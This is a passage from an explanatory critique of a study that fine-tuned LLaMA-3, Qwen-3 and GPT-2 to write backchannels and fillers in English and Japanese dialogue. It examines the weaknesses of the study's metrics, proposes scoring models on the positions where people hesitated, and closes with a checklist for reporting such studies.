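| BLEU | 0.0600 | 0.0697 | 0.0698 | 0.0800 | 0.0544 | 0.0731 |

The second table gives the first three scores for Japanese, where the researchers divided by the number of characters instead of words.

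| Score | LLaMA-3 before | LLaMA-3 after | Qwen-3 before | Qwen-3 after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannels and fillers, share of characters | 0.31% | 7.57% | 0.27% | 0.54% | 0.63% | 2.10% |
| Different types | 90 | 117 | 117 | 133 | 99 | 115 |
| Selected-token perplexity | 256 ± 72 | 29 ± 5 | 749 ± 31 | 90 ± 23 | 195 ± 94 | 54 ± 29 |

BERTScore in Japanese rose for LLaMA-3 and GPT-2 but fell slightly for Qwen-3, from 63.55 to 63.39. BLEU rose for all three models, though Qwen-3's went only from 0.00021 to 0.00036.

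Wang, Lao and colleagues treat a higher share, more types and lower perplexity as improvements. They conclude that fine-tuned models write utterances closer to real human dialogue.

### The share of backchannels and fillers

A rise from 4.29% to 18.61% is an improvement only if the share in human replies is closer to 18.61%. The tables don't include that share, although the researchers had the real replies and could have measured it with the same word list.

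Other figures in the study allow a rough estimate of the human share. The two English corpora contain 127,672 backchannels and fillers in about 150,000 utterances, or 0.85 per utterance. Mayor and colleagues counted 14 words per turn in Switchboard, which would make the share about 6%, and turns of ten words would make it 8.5%. To reach 18.61%, people's utterances would have to average fewer than five words. The share is similarly low in the six dialogues that the researchers print, where the 157 words of the real replies include 10 marked fillers, or 6.4%.

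If the estimate of the human share is right, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-3 and GPT-2 from roughly that share to two or three times as much, and only Qwen-3 ended up near it. But the estimate could be too low, because the word list may catch more than the researchers marked in the transcripts. For example, one of the printed real replies has an unmarked "well" in the middle, which a list could count. A valid comparison would have to count human and model replies the same way.

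In Japanese, Qwen-3 probably produces too few backchannels and fillers. BTSJ has 170,898 of them, or about 1.1 per utterance. Qwen-3's share of 0.54% would match the human share only if people's utterances averaged over 200 characters, which is far too long for conversation. LLaMA-3's share of 7.57% would match at 15 characters, which is at least possible. So the same "improvement" in the tables may have taken one model past the human share in English and left another well short of it in Japanese.

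The English and Japanese percentages are not comparable. A Japanese reply consisting only of "hai" ("yes", two characters) has a share of 50%, while an English reply of "yes" has a share of 100%.

Human figures from other corpora are only a rough guide. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, found that "um", "uh" and "like" made up 6% of the speech in the CANDOR corpus of video calls. About 78% of the uses of "like" were fillers. Wang, Lao and colleagues counted "yeah", "right" and "no" among their most common expressions, but not "like".

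Their single share also combines two behaviours, so a model could say "uh" far too often and "uh-huh" far too seldom and still match the human total. The researchers publish the human share of each common expression, which an evaluator would need to check for this. "Uh" makes up 24.56% of the English total, "yeah" 17.36%, "uh-huh" 13.46%, "well" 7.21% and "right" 6.70%. Comparing the model's mix with these figures, for instance by Jensen-Shannon divergence, would test how well the distributions match more directly than a rising total does.

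A matching share would still be weak evidence, because it is easy to produce. The random-insertion program that Wang, Khasanova and colleagues built has a setting that raises the filler rate almost in proportion, so a user can aim for the human rate. Placing fillers where people do is harder. When the same researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the τ-Voice benchmark's instructions, 71.9% of its fillers were the first word of the turn.

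### The number of types

The number of types rose in all six comparisons, but the share of backchannels and fillers also rose, and a larger sample contains more types. In English, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-3's share of backchannels and fillers to 4.3 times its earlier level, but the number of types only from 73 to 83. In Japanese, the share rose 24-fold and the number of types rose from 90 to 117.

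The tables also give no value for the real replies. Taking equal-sized samples of fillers from the models and the real replies would provide one and show whether each model's range of filler types actually grew.

The counts are also puzzling. In Japanese, Qwen-3 has the smallest share of any model but the most types, at 133, whereas the researchers mention "more than 80 types" in the Japanese data. Perhaps the count treats spelling variants as separate types. Japanese has many such variants because a writer can lengthen or repeat a sound, and the researchers grouped them when listing the most common expressions. A model that spells "yeah" in five ways would then look more varied than one that spells it consistently.

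### Selected-token perplexity

Wang, Lao and colleagues computed perplexity only on the backchannels and fillers that the model itself had written:

PPL = exp(−(1 / Σ fᵢ) Σ fᵢ ln p(wᵢ | cᵢ))

Here wᵢ is a generated backchannel or filler, cᵢ is its context, and fᵢ is its count. LLaMA-3's perplexity of 198 before fine-tuning corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200 for each such token, and its perplexity of 5.3 afterwards corresponds to about 1 in 5.

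The definition leaves open whether i indexes types or occurrences. If it indexes types, each type has a frequency but also many contexts, so cᵢ can't be a single context. If it indexes occurrences, each has its own context, but its count is 1 unless fᵢ means the total for its type. An invented example shows how much this matters. A model writes "uh" 8 times, each time with probability 0.2, and "uh-huh" twice, each time with probability 0.01.

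| Reading of the formula | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Each type has equal weight | (0.2 × 0.01)^(−1/2) | 22.4 |
| Each type has weight by its count | (0.2⁸ × 0.01²)^(−1/10) | 9.1 |
| Each occurrence has weight by its type's count | (0.2⁶⁴ × 0.01⁴)^(−1/68) | 6.0 |

The second reading is ordinary perplexity over the ten tokens and is the most natural. The third counts frequency twice, since "uh" already occurs more often and then gets extra weight for it, so good predictions of a very common filler can mask poor predictions of rare backchannels. The scoring code would show which reading applies. The wide intervals weakly suggest that the score depends heavily on a few types. For LLaMA-3 before fine-tuning, the interval extends 43% of the value on each side, and an average over thousands of separate fillers would normally have a narrower one.

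The markers may also affect the perplexity. Once a fine-tuned model has written the opening marker, it only has to choose which backchannel or filler follows. A model that chose among the fifteen most common English expressions only by their shares in human dialogue would have a perplexity of about 9 on its own choices. Fine-tuned LLaMA-3 and GPT-2 are not far below that, at 5.3 and 7.0. If the calculation used the probability after the marker, much of the drop from 198 could come from learning that the marker introduces a backchannel or filler. That would not explain why Qwen-3's perplexity stayed at 91.

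The starting values could also be too high because the researchers seem to have added the expressions to the vocabulary as new tokens. A model that has never trained on a token has no basis for giving it a sensible probability.

Selected-token perplexity and the share of fillers also partly measure the same thing. If a model samples its tokens and gives "uh" the same probability p at every position, "uh" will make up a share p of its words, and the perplexity of those tokens will be 1/p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.2 makes the model say "uh" 20 times as often and cuts the perplexity from 100 to 5. Both scores would improve, although the model would have learned only to say "uh" more often.

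The main limit of perplexity is that it covers only the tokens the model produced. It measures the probability the model assigned to its own fillers, not whether they were appropriate. A model that opened every turn with "um" at a probability of 0.9 would have a nearly perfect perplexity of 1.1 on those tokens. The score also misses the places where a person would have said "uh-huh" but the model wrote a paragraph.

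### Scoring the places where people hesitated

The remedy is to score the model on people's words, both where they used such tokens and where they did not:

1. Take human conversations that the model has not trained on.
2. At each position, give the model the real words so far and add up the probabilities it gives to all the expressions on the list. Call the total q.
3. Average q over the positions where the person used one of the expressions, and separately over those where the person did not.
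4. Compare the two averages.

A single number can combine the two groups. It is the perplexity of people's decision to use a filler or not:

exp(−(1/T) [Σ ln q + Σ ln(1 − q)])

The first sum is over the positions with a filler, the second is over the positions without one, and T is the total number of positions.

The next table compares three invented models on 1,000 positions. People used a filler at 100 of them. For the fourth column, each model has only one filler, and its own text contains the same mix of contexts.

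| Model | q where people used a filler | q where they did not | Selected-token perplexity of its own fillers | Perplexity of people's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.07 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.22 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

Models A and B both use fillers at the human rate of 10%, but only A has learned anything about where people put them. Model C uses fillers twice as often as people do, mostly in places where people don't. It still gets the best selected-token perplexity of the three, because it assigns high probability to its misplaced fillers. The perplexity of people's decisions ranks the models correctly.

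This method needs no generated text, so the decoding method and length limit do not affect it. It also works when fillers are optional. Someone who said "um" before a name might easily have left it out, so even a perfect model would give q a middling value there. Over many positions, however, the best score still goes to the model whose probabilities match how often people hesitate in such places. The comparison is fair only if both versions of the model use the same tokens, so an evaluator should remove the markers or add up the probabilities of the marked and unmarked forms.

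Bergey and DeDeo made a careful comparison of this kind, although they were studying people and not testing a model. They used the language model Open LLaMA to measure the surprise of each word in CANDOR, defined as −log₂ of the word's probability given the previous 128 tokens. In unbroken stretches of speech, words averaged about 4 bits. A word that followed "um", "uh" or "like" carried 1.71 bits more than otherwise expected, which fits the idea that speakers use fillers to gain time before a word that is hard to find.

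An evaluator can look for the same pattern in generated dialogue by using a separate model to measure how surprising each word is. If the words after a model's "um" are no harder to predict than its other words, the model is adding "um" only for appearance. The test needs a lot of text because the effect holds on average and is a poor guide to any single filler. The hesitations and the length of the preceding word together explained only about 2% of the variation in surprise.

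Bergey and DeDeo compared stretches of speech with and without a backchannel from the listener. Surprise fell over the words before a backchannel, then rose above its usual level. Because surprise might rebound after any low point, they also selected stretches without a backchannel in which surprise had been just as low. The rebound after backchannels was still larger.

The same matching would strengthen a test of a model, because otherwise a model could do well by predicting "uh-huh" after every predictable stretch of speech. A matched test would measure whether the model can distinguish the predictable moments when a listener responded from those when the listener stayed silent. A backchannel's position in the transcript may be off by a word. When Bergey and DeDeo checked 20 backchannels against the recordings by hand, 7 of them fell on the word after the one in the transcript.

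### BLEU and BERTScore

BLEU and BERTScore cover every word of a reply, not only the backchannels and fillers.

The BERTScore gains in English were 1.3 points for LLaMA-3, 3.7 for Qwen-3 and 0.3 for GPT-2. The intervals are about a tenth of a point or less, so the gains are larger than chance variation in the test set. The gains are small, but the gap between matched and mismatched answers in RECOM was also small, so a chance level is needed to tell whether they matter. If Wang, Lao and colleagues used the software's standard encoder for English, a score of 80 is below the baseline of about 83 for random pairs of web sentences, though the baseline for short spoken replies is probably lower.

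Fine-tuning raised BLEU by 0.010 to 0.019 in English. These gains are also larger than their intervals, but no larger than the differences due to the choice of model. Qwen-3 scored 0.0698 before fine-tuning and LLaMA-3 scored 0.0697 after it, although LLaMA-3 was by then using 3.5 times as many backchannels and fillers. The researchers don't report the maximum n-gram length or the smoothing rule, both of which strongly affect BLEU on short replies.

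Part of each gain probably comes from common words. A model that has learned to write "uh", "yeah" and "you know" will match more words in almost any real reply, including replies to other contexts, so its chance level will rise too. Scoring shuffled replies before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the gain depends on the context, which could be anywhere from none to all of it.

The markers could inflate both scores. For example, the reply "um yeah" shares no words with the reference "uh right". With a marker on each side of every expression, the reply has six tokens, four of which match the reference. Models that have not been fine-tuned seldom write the markers, so only the fine-tuned ones would benefit.

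Qwen-3's Japanese BLEU rose from 0.00021 to 0.00036, but the change is meaningless because both scores are so close to 0, and the intervals overlap. Scores this low may mean that the program did not split the Japanese text into words and so found a match only when a whole stretch of text was identical. Qwen-3's BERTScore fell by 0.16 points, which is more than the intervals account for but too little to matter.

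### What the five scores show together

After fine-tuning, the share of fillers, the number of types and BLEU rose in all six comparisons (three models in two languages), selected-token perplexity fell in all six, and BERTScore rose in five. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed how the models write and moved them towards the vocabulary of transcribed speech. In one printed example, a speaker on a phone call describes an election as a choice between the lesser of two evils. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3 continued with an essay-style definition of the phrase. Afterwards it agreed that "it always seems to be that way" and asked what the other big issue was.

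Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that raises the probability of "uh", "um" and "yeah" everywhere will produce more of them, use a few more types, have a lower perplexity on them and share a few more words with the references. Four or five scores will therefore improve for the same reason. None of them distinguishes this model from one that has learned when people hesitate and when they signal that they are listening.

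The examples suggest that LLaMA-3 learned some of this. In one, the fine-tuned model used no fillers, which the researchers cite as a sign that it does not overuse them. But one example is weaker evidence than a share of 18.61% over the whole test. In another, the model wrote "uh-huh" in the middle of its own turn while giving directions. The researchers read this as confirming what the other person had just said, but a confirmation is odd in that position.

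Wang, Lao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no large human evaluation and plan to ask native speakers of English and Japanese to judge the generated dialogues. In the researchers' tests, fine-tuning did little harm to the models' other abilities. They trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings to label the dialogue acts in MapTask. Accuracy fell from 45.3% to 42.9% for Qwen-3 and from 56.6% to 55.7% for GPT-2, and rose from 45.4% to 51.2% for LLaMA-3.

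### A checklist for reporting

A study of backchannels and fillers in generated dialogue should report:

- the human share of backchannels and of fillers, separately, from the same word list and the same contexts as the model's
- the number of types in equal-sized samples of fillers from the model and from people
- where in the turn the fillers fall, for the model and for people
- the exact weighting in any selected-token perplexity, and the model's probabilities where people used such tokens and where they did not
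- the chance level for BLEU and BERTScore, the human level if there is a second reply, and the settings of both programs
- how the test set was split from the training data, and how many contexts it has
- the decoding method, the rule for ending a reply, and what happens to text written for the other speaker
- whether markers stayed in the text during scoring
- intervals from resampling whole conversations
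- what human judges saw and which question they answered, even if there were only a few of them

Every model should also be tested on the same contexts. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues fixed 300 test positions in advance, with at most three from any conversation. When one model returned an empty reply at one position, they dropped that position for all models.
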